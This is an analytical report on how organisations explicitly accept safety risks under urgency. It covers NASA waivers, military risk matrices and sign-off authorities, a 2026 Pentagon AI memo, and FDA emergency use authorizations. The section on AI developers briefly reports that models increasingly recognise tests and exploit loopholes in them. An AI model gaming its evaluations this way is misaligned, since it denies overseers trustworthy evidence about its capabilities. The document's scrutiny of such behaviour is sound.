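# Making explicit the risk accepted when safety is traded against urgency

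## What does it mean to accept a risk explicitly?

Risk acceptance is a decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to go ahead with something despite a stated risk of harm. Safety engineers need the idea because almost nothing they build is perfectly safe, and somebody has to decide when it is safe enough to use. Rules make much of that decision in advance, for instance by setting how long a test must run. But organisations under pressure from war, epidemics, deadlines or competition sometimes go ahead with less evidence or weaker protection than their own rules require. The US military, NASA and medicines regulators have formal procedures for doing so. Companies that build the most capable AI systems face a similar choice when they release a model, but their procedures are much newer.

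A hypothetical company makes infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, and has a software update due to ship on Friday. The update fixes a fault that makes the low-battery alarm sound late. Company rules require every update to run for 100 hours on a test bench without a failure, and by Friday morning this one will have run for 40. Hospitals install updates only on maintenance weekends, and the next one is three weeks away.

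When the risk is accepted silently, the project manager stops the test at 40 hours, reschedules it for next week and ships the update. Nobody lies, but the task list shows only a new date for the test, and the hospitals reasonably assume that the software passed the usual tests. If a pump freezes after 60 hours, an investigator will struggle to establish whether anyone decided that 40 hours was enough and, if so, who.

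When the company accepts the risk explicitly, the update still ships on Friday, but the head of patient safety first signs a one-page note. The note describes the danger (a freeze during a long infusion that 40 hours of testing would not reveal) and the effect of waiting (three more weeks of late alarms). The company considered shipping to only one hospital but rejected this because all of them have the faulty alarm. Testing continues over the weekend, so the update has run about 40 hours longer on the test bench than on any ward pump. If the test fails, every hospital goes back to the old software. The permission lapses at noon on Monday unless the test has passed. The hospitals get a copy of the note, and the company's safety board reviews the decision the following week.

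### The terms

*System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for safety engineering on military systems, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, an unplanned event causing death, injury or damage. It defines risk as the combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. In the pump case, the hazard is a possible software fault.

Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards currently in place. Safeguards planned for later do not reduce it. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), which applies the idea to AI, takes a similar definition from the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also adopts the framework's point that residual risk falls on users and affected communities as well as on the organisation. This means that the people who accept the risk are often not the ones who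 would be hurt.

A safety margin is the distance between expected conditions and the point at which harm becomes likely, including some allowance for being wrong. If the longest ordinary infusion lasts 72 hours, a 100-hour test leaves a margin of 28 hours, while a 40-hour test leaves no margin and the last 32 hours of that infusion untested.

A waiver is written permission not to meet a requirement that would otherwise apply. NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010), the agency's rulebook for exceptions to its safety requirements, also has "deviations", which differ from waivers only in that a project gets them before the requirement is formally fixed for it rather than afterwards.

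The acceptance authority is the person or body entitled to accept a risk of a given level. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that this authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The definition is circular in a sense, because it specifies who decides but leaves how much risk is tolerable to other rules and to judgment. The department also requires the authority to accept the risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. A signature given on those terms shows that someone entitled to decide was willing to go ahead, but not that they were right to. *Acceptable Misalignment* makes a similar distinction between a risk that society accepts and one that is ethically acceptable.

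People can accept a risk without saying so. Under NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), risk acceptance "can be deliberate or not", depending on whether the decision-makers recognised the risk. Someone who decides not to investigate a possible danger beyond a first rough impression may have accepted it without noticing. NASA requires the same justification for these implicit decisions as for explicit ones. One of its examples, cutting back a commitment to carry out flight tests, is close to the pump case.

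So the project manager in the silent version accepted a risk too, but in the explicit version somebody with authority knows the risk, states it and answers for it. NIST's definition for computer security is comparable. By authorising a system to operate, a senior official "explicitly" accepts the risk to the agency and to individuals. NASA assigns each acceptance to one named person and rules out committees, presumably because a committee makes it hard to identify who decided.

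### Lowering a standard and granting an exception

The pump company could meet its standard by running the full 100 hours or by substituting a test at least as demanding. NASA calls this substitution "tailoring." Local safety officials can approve a reworded requirement if it fully serves the purpose of the original and adds no risk. If it adds risk, the project needs a waiver.

Or the company could lower the standard by changing the rule to 40 hours. Any update with at least 40 hours would then comply, so nobody would have to sign for a shortfall and nothing would expire.

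An exception leaves the rule at 100 hours and lets this one update through. The missing 60 hours stay recorded as outstanding until somebody completes them.

Lowering a standard isn't always wrong. Perhaps 100 hours was a guess that ten years of experience has shown to be excessive, and people learn to ignore rules that nobody can meet. But rewriting a rule to meet one deadline is a problem because the new rule then applies to every later update, including those with no deadline. To address this, NASA treats both relaxing a safety requirement and waiving it as risk acceptance, so a manager must provide the same justification and get the same signatures for either.

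In practice, an exception can come close to being a new rule. NASA allows "fleet" waivers, which cover many items of the same design. And if people renew an exception every time it expires, they end up with a lower standard that nobody adopted, a drift that safety researchers call the normalisation of deviance.

### Eight questions for any such decision

An outsider can check whether an organisation accepted a risk properly by looking in the record for answers to eight questions. NASA's waiver form has boxes for most of these answers.

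1. What is the hazard, and who is exposed? On the form, the requester marks separately whether the public, NASA staff and contractors' staff are in danger. For people who knowingly run a risk, such as crew, NASA also requires their managers' consent. The pump patients have nobody in that role.

2. How large and how uncertain is the residual risk? "Low" can mean that someone measured the risk and found it small, or that nobody has looked. NASA wants the change in risk put into figures, then the net change once mitigation is in place, with the analysis attached.

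3. Which normal requirement is unmet? The requester copies out the exact text of the requirement and sets beside it the exact text of whatever will replace it.

4. What would delay cost, and whom? Three more weeks of late alarms is a cost to patients. A missed sales target is a cost to the company, and it deserves a different weight. The form has no box for this. The nearest is a general justification, where the requester explains why the work can't meet its objectives without relief.

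5. Which alternatives did the decision-maker reject? NASA managers must record the serious contenders, with the risk results and the arguments for and against each. Without this a reader can't tell a forced choice from a convenient one.

6. Who signed, and did they have the authority?

7. When does the permission end, and on what conditions? NASA gives sample answers such as "until launch" or a named month, and tells requesters to be as specific as possible.

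8. Who learns of the decision, and who reviews it? *Waiver FAQs*, a NASA guidance document, gives the reason for telling the next level up: people there may be relying on the requirement, for instance in a risk analysis of a larger system, and those who waive it may not know. The hospitals in the silent version were in just this position.

### Why urgency is a good reason and a dangerous one

Delay also harms people. If the pump company waits three weeks to follow its rule, it accepts the risk of late alarms for those three weeks. It would be odd to call waiting the cautious option without comparing that risk with the risk of not waiting.

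NASA allows for this with a "real-time" waiver, meant for needs that nobody foresaw. One permitted ground is that prompt work would avoid an operational constraint, in which case officials must compare the risk of the constraint with the risk of the waiver. Staff at the worksite analyse the change in risk, the lead safety official there reviews the analysis, and it goes into the operation's log. The senior manager on site makes a reasonable attempt to reach the people who would normally be involved. Then the senior safety official and the senior manager both sign the waiver, which covers only the immediate operation and a specific period. If one of these officials is absent and time is critical, that person can agree by telephone, but the operational lead must write the agreement down before the work starts. The usual officials review the waiver at the earliest opportunity, and the paperwork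 must reach the waiver coordinator within three business days. The procedure saves time only by shortening the chain of approvals, and it keeps the record largely intact.

Urgency is easy to abuse because the person who feels the deadline is often the person who judges the risk. To the pump company's project manager, missing Friday's deadline is a certainty that colleagues will ask about on Monday, while the frozen pump is improbable and would happen to a stranger. Even an honest person can come to underestimate the risk when a lower estimate would let the work go on.

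NASA's main defence is to split the decision. A safety official decides whether the request is within policy, and NASA states that signing it does not mean accepting the risk. A manager, who must be senior to the requester, accepts the risk. Under the 2022 requirements, the technical authority (the official responsible for the technical standards at stake) also signs, and if that official disagrees, the decision goes one level up.

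It is less clear how well this works. The manager who accepts the risk is usually also responsible for the schedule, and seniority may add to the pressure. NASA wants its leaders to increase "decision velocity" within agreed limits of risk. Most of the protection probably comes from the second signature, by someone who isn't responsible for the deadline.

### The same decision at an AI company

A general-purpose AI system can perform many kinds of tasks, from writing software to answering expert questions in biology. Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable of these systems. A pump's makers can list most of the ways it might hurt someone because it has only one job, but the list for a general-purpose model has no obvious end.

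Before a release, developers run dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could give real help with threats such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They then add safeguards, such as output filters, user vetting and monitoring for misuse. Many publish a system card, which describes how they trained and tested the model. The policy that guides these steps is called a frontier safety framework, and it sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards and who decides. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. *Second key update* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), which presents an earlier instalment of the same project, warns that implementation "can be mixed".

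Some of these releases already look like risk acceptance. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests are also becoming less reliable, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Unlike the pump company, which knew its test was unfinished, an AI developer can finish every test and still miss a dangerous capability.

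A safety margin should absorb this kind of error. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the margin should cover capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that users get round or switch off. The paper finds that developers often leave the margin out.

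The pressure comes mostly from competition. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the survey, developers have to trade speed to market against thorough safety testing. Delay can harm the public here too, since people use these systems in healthcare and scientific research. But a rival's release date is a different kind of emergency from a faulty alarm. It also lets developers argue, as the pump company could not, that a model adds little danger (its marginal risk) to what rivals' models already pose, however large its total, or absolute, risk may be.

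Developers' policies can allow in advance for standards to be lowered. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that may change its danger thresholds, with board approval and input from outside advisers, if public evidence shows that more capable models can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. This would lower the standard itself rather than grant an exception to it, but the change would be made openly and by a named authority. The same developer promises protective measures sufficient to continue "in a safe manner", and the reviewers fairly object that it should define this phrase more precisely. Without a definition, nobody can say how much residual risk the board would be accepting.

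In older safety-critical industries, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI developers argue for the safety of their models, finds that this decision is only implicit in the developers' system cards and releases. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for validating a developer's risk acceptance before release. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Outsiders know even less about how AI developers decide to use a new model inside the company, where the most advanced systems are often used first.

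## Who may accept a safety risk in the US military, and for how long?

The US military sorts each known safety risk into one of four levels, and the level determines who must sign to accept it. For weapons and other equipment, the method comes from *System Safety*, the Department of Defense standard that engineers usually call MIL-STD-882E. Its main text dates from 2012. DeLuca and Vega report in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that a change in September 2023 added material on civilian harm, and that a working group has since listed 62 gaps that a successor might fill. The department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, so recent documents use that name.

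### From a hazard to a signature

A project team first writes down how it will manage safety. It then looks for hazards in the hardware, the software and how people will use the system, rates each one and lists ways to reduce the risk. The standard ranks these from most to least effective: designing the hazard out, altering the design, adding protective devices, adding warning devices, and using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Teams should avoid relying on the last group alone where a mishap could kill or maim. Once the team has verified that its measures work, someone with the right authority accepts the remaining risk. The project office then tracks the hazard until the military disposes of the system.

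The rating combines severity (what a mishap could do) with probability (how likely a mishap is, usually over the life of one item).

| Probability | Catastrophic: death, permanent total disability, or a loss of $10M or more | Critical: permanent partial disability, three or more people in hospital, or $1M to $10M | Marginal: lost work days, or $100K to $1M | Negligible: no lost work day, and under $100K |
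|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The mandatory part of the standard sets the severity bounds and the one-in-a-million threshold, while the other probability figures are examples from an appendix. A project must write down the figures it uses and get formal approval to change the matrix.

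The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, sets who may accept each level of risk. The program manager, who runs one project, accepts Low and Medium risks. An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of related projects, accepts Serious risks. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, who is in charge of buying equipment for a whole service such as the Air Force, or to the department-wide official above. A program manager can therefore accept a risk of death if its probability is under one in a million.

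Serious and High risks also need the formal concurrence of a user representative. For a test, this is the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed to the risk. The representative must be at the same level as the acceptance authority, presumably because a junior officer would find it hard to refuse a senior one. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on the acceptance rules, Gill (2012) describes concurrence as a recommendation, since the authority can still reject a risk that the users would take. But the standard requires concurrence before the decision, which implies that users can also block an acceptance. Soldiers therefore have a command that represents them, but civilians who live near a test range have no representative of their own.

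### Acceptance before exposure

The previous edition of the standard defined residual risk as the risk left after a project had implemented or exhausted all its safeguards, and somebody accepted that risk once. On 7 March 2007 the department began to require acceptance before people, equipment or the environment could be exposed to a known hazard. Rodriguez explained in *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) that the old concept no longer fitted because people work with prototypes long before all the safeguards exist. The old concept had also encouraged teams to "close" a hazard and stop looking for ways to reduce it.

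MIL-STD-882E therefore dropped the term. It defines initial risk as the first assessment, and target risk as the level the project expects to reach once its planned safeguards work. Event risk is the level during a particular test, demonstration or fielding, with the system as it stands at the time. The acceptance authority signs to accept the event risk, which is close to residual risk in NIST's sense.

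Gill explains that a risk acceptance holds for a given configuration of the system, used in a given way and environment. It has no standard term in months or years. If the risk turns out to be higher than thought, the project needs a new acceptance before exposure continues, so one hazard can need several signatures over the life of a system.

When a system already in service proves more dangerous than expected, Gill advises accepting the higher risk for a specified period, long enough to find the money and install the fix, and meanwhile giving crews new signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The department could instead ground the fleet until the fix is in place, but Gill notes that this is generally unacceptable to the forces that need it. The advice is sensible, but the interim measures are the weakest kind in the standard's ranking, so if the fix is late, crews may still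 face a deadly hazard with little protection.

### A test that stops early

A hypothetical shoulder-fired missile has a safety switch that keeps its motor from igniting while a soldier loads it. If the switch fails, the soldier dies, so the severity is Catastrophic. The team plans to test 3,000 switches, one loading each. If none fails, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because the upper limit is then roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The hazard's probability would be Remote and its risk Serious, a level that a program executive officer can accept.

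But a unit deploys next month and wants the missile, so the program manager stops after 1,000 tests, with no failures. The switch is as safe as before, but the weaker evidence raises the upper limit on its failure rate to 3 in 1,000, and the hazard becomes Occasional. A Catastrophic hazard rated Occasional is a High risk, so the decision moves up to the component acquisition executive, and a more senior user representative has to concur.

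The standard requires every project to keep a hazard tracking system. The entry for this decision might read as follows, where 1 means Catastrophic, C means Occasional, and D means Remote.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard and mishap | Safety switch fails during loading. Motor ignites and kills the loader. |
| Initial risk | 1C, High |
| Target risk | 1D, Serious, once 3,000 switches have passed |
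| Event risk | 1C, High, for this deployment |
| Measures considered | Second switch (rejected, eight months' work). Loading by one soldier with others 50 metres away (adopted). |
| Verification | 1,000 of 3,000 switch tests done, no failures. Upper limit 3 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. |
| Concurrence | User representative, by name, at the executive's level |
| Acceptance | Component acquisition executive, by name, dated before shipment |
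| Limits | 200 missiles with this switch, one named unit, until the tests finish or 30 June |

The required fields cover everything here except the limits, which a careful team would add. They also have no place for the reason for the hurry, and neither does NASA's waiver form.

The example depends on the project's choice of confidence level, which the standard's rules on probability don't set. A team that preferred to keep the decision with a lower authority could point out that it had seen no failures and leave the hazard at Remote. Whether missing evidence sends a decision to a higher authority depends largely on whether the team counts uncertainty as risk.

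Engineers can't estimate the failure rate of a unique piece of software from past data, so the standard bases the required analysis and testing on how bad a failure could be and how much control the software has. If software could cause a death and no one would have a chance to step in, the team must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code and carry out in-depth safety testing. If any of this work is unfinished, the software's contribution to risk counts as High. The program manager must then either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk, and must record the decision. Had the infusion pump been a military system, the head of the service's buying organisation would probably have had to sign off on the missing 60 hours.

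### New titles for the people who sign

In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace the program executive officers. He described each new executive as "the single accountable official" (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* lets them move money and quickly change a system's features to deliver on time. The Army planned to replace a dozen program executive offices with six of these executives (Sherman, 2025, *Army identifies leadership slate for sweeping acquisition overhaul*). The Air Force had them in all 17 of its portfolios by 4 July 2026 (Air Force News Service, *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*).

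The new executives presumably take over the authority to accept Serious risks. The 2020 instruction refers to officials at "program executive officer-level", and AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), a notice for the Air Force's acquisition staff, treats the two titles as synonyms in its process guide until the policies are updated. The notice also reports that the Air Force has delegated more decisions to these executives, including whether a project may enter its next phase, with exceptions for certain major programs. It doesn't mention safety risks, so the component acquisition executive probably still decides whether to accept High ones.

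The change could still affect how people use the signature. A portfolio executive now has more power over a project and is more personally accountable for its speed. Caroline Bean, a portfolio executive at DISA, which runs the military's information systems, told companies that the aim was to "get it out in the field and accept more risk". Bean was talking about buying technology through pilots and prototypes, where the risk is often just wasted money. But the same official may also have to decide whether to accept a Serious safety risk, and the user representative is then the main check from outside the buying organisation.

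### Commanders in the field

Once troops are using equipment in training or combat, a different set of rules applies alongside the standard. The Department of the Army's manual *Risk Management* (ATP 5-19, 2021) makes the commander the acceptance authority for an operation. Staff identify and assess the hazards (enemy action as well as accidents), develop controls, put them in place and supervise the results. A higher commander tells subordinates how much risk he or she is willing to accept, called the "risk tolerance", and subordinates pass anything above that level back up. One of the manual's principles is to accept no unnecessary risk.

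Planners record this on a worksheet, DD Form 2977. They enter the mission, the date and the name of the preparer, then break the mission into smaller tasks. For each task they enter the hazard, the initial risk level, the control, who will carry it out and how, and the residual risk level. They then enter the overall residual risk and a supervision plan. The approving officer marks the mission approved or disapproved and can add guidance. The form also has space for later reviews and lessons learned. It suits a task with an obvious end, such as a road march.

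When time is short, the Army lets leaders apply the same steps by judgment, without the form. A patrol under fire probably could not do anything else. NASA's real-time waiver, by contrast, saves time on approvals but still requires a written entry before work starts. Under the Army's approach, the form may be missing in the cases where an investigator would most want a record, though an order or a radio log may preserve some of the information.

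For hazards that last, the Army has used a more formal document, the Certificate of Risk Acceptance. The Department of the Army's *Mishap Risk Management* (2007), a pamphlet numbered DA PAM 385-30 and revised in 2010, provides for the certificate in cases such as a base that keeps operating outside a safety standard. The pamphlet's table of who may accept a risk takes account of both its level and how long the exposure will last. *The Army Safety and Occupational Health Program*, the Army's main safety regulation, later absorbed the pamphlet's process.

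Duration matters because small risks add up. A hazard with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone each day has about a 3.6 per cent chance of doing so within a year. A commander might reasonably accept it for a weekend exercise, but accepting it permanently would bind successors who had no say. MIL-STD-882E handles time less directly, through the life of an item or the configuration the authority signed for.

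### Can a matrix rank risks?

The best-known criticism of risk matrices like the one in MIL-STD-882E is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Cox showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, or give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. He argued that using a matrix can be worse than choosing at random where severe mishaps tend to be rare and mild ones common.

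The military's own figures produce such a reversal. Suppose one hazard has a 2 in a million chance of causing a $10 million loss. It is Catastrophic and Remote, so the matrix rates the risk Serious, but the expected loss is $20. Another hazard has a 9 in 1,000 chance of causing a $900,000 loss. It is Marginal and Occasional, so the risk is only Medium, but the expected loss is $8,100. A senior official must accept the first risk, while the program manager may accept the second, even though its expected loss is about 400 times larger.

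Part of the trouble is that the Remote band spans a factor of 1,000 in probability. According to slides from a 2005 meeting of the NDIA, a defence industry association, a committee chose the numbers and didn't have enough levels to lower the probability by a factor of ten at each one. The one-in-a-million line came from munitions work, where it "seemed" unapproachable.

Another problem is that the rating per missile does not reflect the number of missiles. At the upper limit of 3 in 1,000, the chance that at least one of the 200 missiles kills its loader is about 45 per cent. For 20 missiles it is about 6 per cent, yet the rating is High in both cases. The standard offers a separate verbal scale for whole fleets and advises teams to state the fleet's size.

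A defender of the matrix can reply that its main purpose is to determine who must decide whether to accept a risk. An official might reasonably want to hear about anything that could kill someone or destroy a $10 million asset, even when the average loss is tiny, and a rough table that everybody understands identifies such risks quickly. This is a fair answer to the $20 example. It works less well for the other risk, which stays with the program manager because of where two of the matrix's boundaries happen to fall. A team whose estimate is just above a boundary is also tempted to look for a reason to lower it. A record that gives the probability itself and the number of items would at least let the person signing see how close the estimate was to a boundary.

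### The January 2026 AI strategy memo

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued three memos that set a "wartime-speed" agenda for AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) instructs its leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The memo doesn't define alignment, which usually means how far an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

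The chief digital and AI office must get the newest models to users within 30 days of public release, and the ability to do this becomes a primary criterion for buying models. Hegseth also wants to eliminate "blockers", which include test and evaluation, certification and authorisations to operate. An authorisation to operate is an explicit acceptance of risk. In the memo, Hegseth calls for faster reciprocity, meaning that one office relies on another's authorisation.

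A monthly Barrier Removal Board, set up by the under secretary for research and engineering, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. MIL-STD-882E and the instruction that sets who must sign to accept a risk under it are not statutes, so on a plain reading the board could waive them for an AI system. Civilian agencies can also waive AI requirements, under their own rules. The memo doesn't require the board to give reasons, set an end date or consult user representatives, but an office that denies the AI chief's request for data must justify the denial within seven days.

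Hegseth had the authority to set policy for the department, and the memo is clear about who decided. It is also fairly clear about the danger of delay, which is that adversaries could catch up with the United States. It says little about most of the other questions that an acceptance of risk should answer. "Imperfect alignment" could mean a chatbot that invents a travel rule or an agent that picks the wrong target, and the memo doesn't estimate either risk or identify who would be hurt. It names types of requirement that get in the way, but no specific requirement that a specific system fails to meet. It doesn't discuss alternatives, such as moving fast with office tools and more slowly with weapons. It sets no end date and describes the race as lasting "for the foreseeable future". It orders monthly reviews of how fast the leading projects are deployed, but no similar tracking of harm.

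So the memo is not a risk acceptance under MIL-STD-882E, and its supporters could say it was never meant to be. It resembles the risk tolerance that an Army commander passes down, with individual decisions still to follow. But a tolerance is useful only if it includes a level of risk. A program manager rating an AI targeting aid can tell from the memo that senior leaders will notice a delay, but not whether a Serious risk is now acceptable, or a High one.

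There are serious arguments for the memo. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports the view that late adoption could weaken deterrence because adversaries are adding AI to their own forces. Hegseth also argues that newer models are becoming more robust. If so, slow approval could keep worse ones in service. Delay also endangers soldiers who face a better-equipped enemy, much as a late alarm endangers patients.

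Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department will measure success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. This overstates things a little, because the memo also calls for measures of "mission impact", but reliability is not among the metrics it lists. A stronger objection is that a single comparison can't hold for every use. Fixing mistakes quickly works well for software that drafts memos but badly where the first mistake kills someone. The memo's projects extend to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

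The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy repeats this trade-off in its own AI strategy. It also reports that daily users of GenAI.mil, the department's main platform for generative AI, rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Most of that use may be harmless office work. The memo's effect on how more dangerous systems are treated depends on what the Barrier Removal Board has waived, and the memo doesn't require the board to publish that.

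## How does an emergency use authorization permit a medical product on less evidence?

Medicines regulators can also relax their rules in an emergency, but they must publish each decision and their reasons for it, unlike the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board. An emergency use authorization (EUA) lets people in the United States use a medical product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, or an approved one for a new purpose. Congress created the EUA in November 2003 for military emergencies and extended it to civilian ones in July 2004. The rules are in the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, section 360bbb-3 of title 21.

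### From an emergency to a permission

A cabinet member must first determine that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one. The Secretary of Homeland Security can cite the risk of a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack on the country, or identify such an agent as a material threat. The Secretary of Defense can cite a heightened risk of attack on US forces. The Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) can cite a public health emergency that affects national security. The HHS secretary then declares that circumstances justify emergency authorizations, and FDA can authorize a particular product only after that declaration. For COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, the determination came on 4 February 2020 and the declaration on 27 March.

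One official therefore judges the emergency and another judges the product. This separation is weaker than it looks, because FDA is part of the health secretary's department and uses power the secretary delegates to it.

FDA then applies four criteria, all of them easier to meet than the rules for full approval or absent from those rules altogether.

| | EUA | Full approval |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Serious or life-threatening, and linked to the declared threat | Any disease, including a mild one |
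| Effectiveness | Reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", using trial data "if available" | Substantial evidence of effectiveness, normally from well-controlled trials |
| Benefits and risks | Known and potential benefits outweigh known and potential risks | Evidence that the product is safe for the use on its label, with benefits that outweigh its risks |
| Alternatives | No adequate, approved and available alternative | No such test, so FDA can approve a tenth drug for the same illness |

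A drug with one promising but uncontrolled study could pass the EUA test for effectiveness but would almost certainly fail the test for full approval. Because the EUA statute refers to "potential" benefits and risks, FDA can count benefits that have not been demonstrated, but it must also count risks that have not yet been observed. The statute sets no numerical thresholds for these judgments. It also leaves the decision to the agency's discretion, which makes an EUA hard to challenge in court.

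### The conditions

As far as the emergency allows, FDA must make sure health workers know that the product is unapproved, what its significant benefits and risks are, and how much about them is unknown. Patients get a fact sheet with the same information. The sheet must also include their option to refuse the product and the consequences of refusing. Adverse events must be monitored and reported, and the manufacturer must keep records that FDA can inspect.

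FDA can limit who distributes the product, who administers it and which patients receive it. It can also require further data on safety and effectiveness, but the statute doesn't require it to do so, so an EUA doesn't automatically oblige a company to finish its trial.

The agency must review each EUA periodically. It can revise or revoke one if the emergency has passed, if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if doing so is needed to protect public health. The health secretary can also terminate the declaration, which ends every EUA issued under it, but must first give companies enough notice to dispose of their stock. Patients who have started on an unapproved product can continue if their doctor finds it necessary.

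### The anthrax vaccine and the right to refuse

Under the military's safety standard, a user representative speaks for the soldiers exposed to a risk. With an EUA, each person is asked whether to accept the risk, and the first use of the EUA statute showed that this makes a substantial difference.

In 1998 the Department of Defense began requiring troops to be vaccinated against anthrax. FDA had licensed the vaccine decades earlier, but several service members argued in court that the licence did not cover inhaled anthrax, the form a weapon would cause. On 22 December 2003 a federal judge, Emmet Sullivan, ordered the department to stop vaccinating troops without their consent. Eight days later FDA declared that the vaccine worked whatever the route of exposure. In October 2004 Sullivan overturned that finding because the agency had not given the public a proper chance to comment, and he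 again barred compulsory vaccination.

The department then turned to the new law. In December 2004 it determined that there was a significant potential for a military emergency. The health secretary made a declaration in January, and FDA issued the first EUA on 27 January 2005. The department had to tell troops that they could refuse the vaccine without punishment, and about half of those offered it refused. The EUA lapsed in January 2006. By then FDA had repeated its review, this time with public comment, and again found the vaccine effective against inhaled anthrax. The department announced a return to compulsory vaccination in October 2006.

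So the EUA allowed vaccination to resume, but only by leaving the decision to the people who would bear the risk. A commander could fairly object that a half-vaccinated unit is poorly defended against a biological weapon. Congress had provided for this in a separate law, section 1107a of title 10. Under it, only the President can waive service members' right to refuse an EUA product, by determining in writing that the right is not in the interests of national security. No President used this power for COVID-19 vaccines. Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin ordered troops to take them on 24 August 2021, a day after FDA fully approved Pfizer's, and the order covered only approved vaccines.

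Civilians' right to refuse is narrower than the fact sheet might suggest. In July 2021 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the statute only requires providers to tell people they have the option to refuse. Employers and universities could still require vaccination, so someone who refused could lose their job.

### Hydroxychloroquine

On 19 March 2020 President Trump said that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, could be a "game changer" against COVID-19. Nine days later FDA issued an EUA for supplies of hydroxychloroquine and a related drug, chloroquine, from the national stockpile. The evidence consisted of laboratory studies and limited reports on patients. The EUA covered only hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. Rick Bright, who ran the federal office that requested the EUA, later alleged in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees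 had pressed for much wider access and that the EUA was a compromise.

On 5 June, researchers running RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced their results. Of the 1,542 patients who received hydroxychloroquine, 25.7 per cent died within 28 days, compared with 23.5 per cent of the 3,132 patients who received usual care. The FDA revoked the EUA on 15 June, 79 days after issuing it, because the drugs were unlikely to work and could disturb the heart's rhythm.

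The case suggests that "may be effective" is too weak a test to stop the authorization of a product that a President is enthusiastic about. The power to revoke worked much better, but it depended on a proper trial run by researchers in another country.

### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from a disease, including their antibodies. The main evidence for using it against COVID-19 came from a programme led by the Mayo Clinic, which analysed about 35,000 hospital patients. All of them had received plasma, so the researchers could compare different kinds of plasma treatment but could not compare treated patients with similar untreated ones. Among roughly 3,000 patients for whom the researchers had tested the donated plasma, 8.9 per cent of those given plasma rich in antibodies died within a week, compared with 13.7 per cent of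 those given plasma with few.

FDA issued an EUA for plasma on 23 August 2020, the day before the Republican convention opened and a day after Trump had accused a "deep state" at the agency of delaying treatments. At the announcement, FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 sick people. The real difference was about 5 in 100. The death rate was 35 per cent lower in relative terms (1 − 8.9/13.7), which Hahn misstated as 35 lives saved per 100 patients. Plasma could not have saved that many within the week, since only about 14 in 100 died even in the worse group. The comparison was between stronger and weaker plasma, so it could not show how many patients would have died without any.

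Hahn apologised the next day. The agency's written documents had been more careful and had called for randomised trials, and outside scientists could find the mistake from the published figures. Political pressure may have distorted the account of the evidence more than the decision, which the loose criteria arguably permitted. RECOVERY later tested plasma in a trial of 11,558 patients, and the death rate was 24 per cent both with plasma and without it. FDA narrowed the EUA twice in 2021, eventually to patients with weakened immune systems.

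### The vaccines

For vaccines, FDA required stronger evidence than the statute does, because millions of healthy people would take them. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (6 October 2020) asked for at least one large trial showing safety and efficacy in a "clear and compelling manner". The vaccine had to prevent at least 50 per cent of cases, and the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 30 per cent. At least half the participants needed two months of follow-up after their last dose. FDA also wanted about five severe cases in the placebo group to check that the vaccine did not make the disease worse. It promised a public meeting of its outside advisers before any decision.

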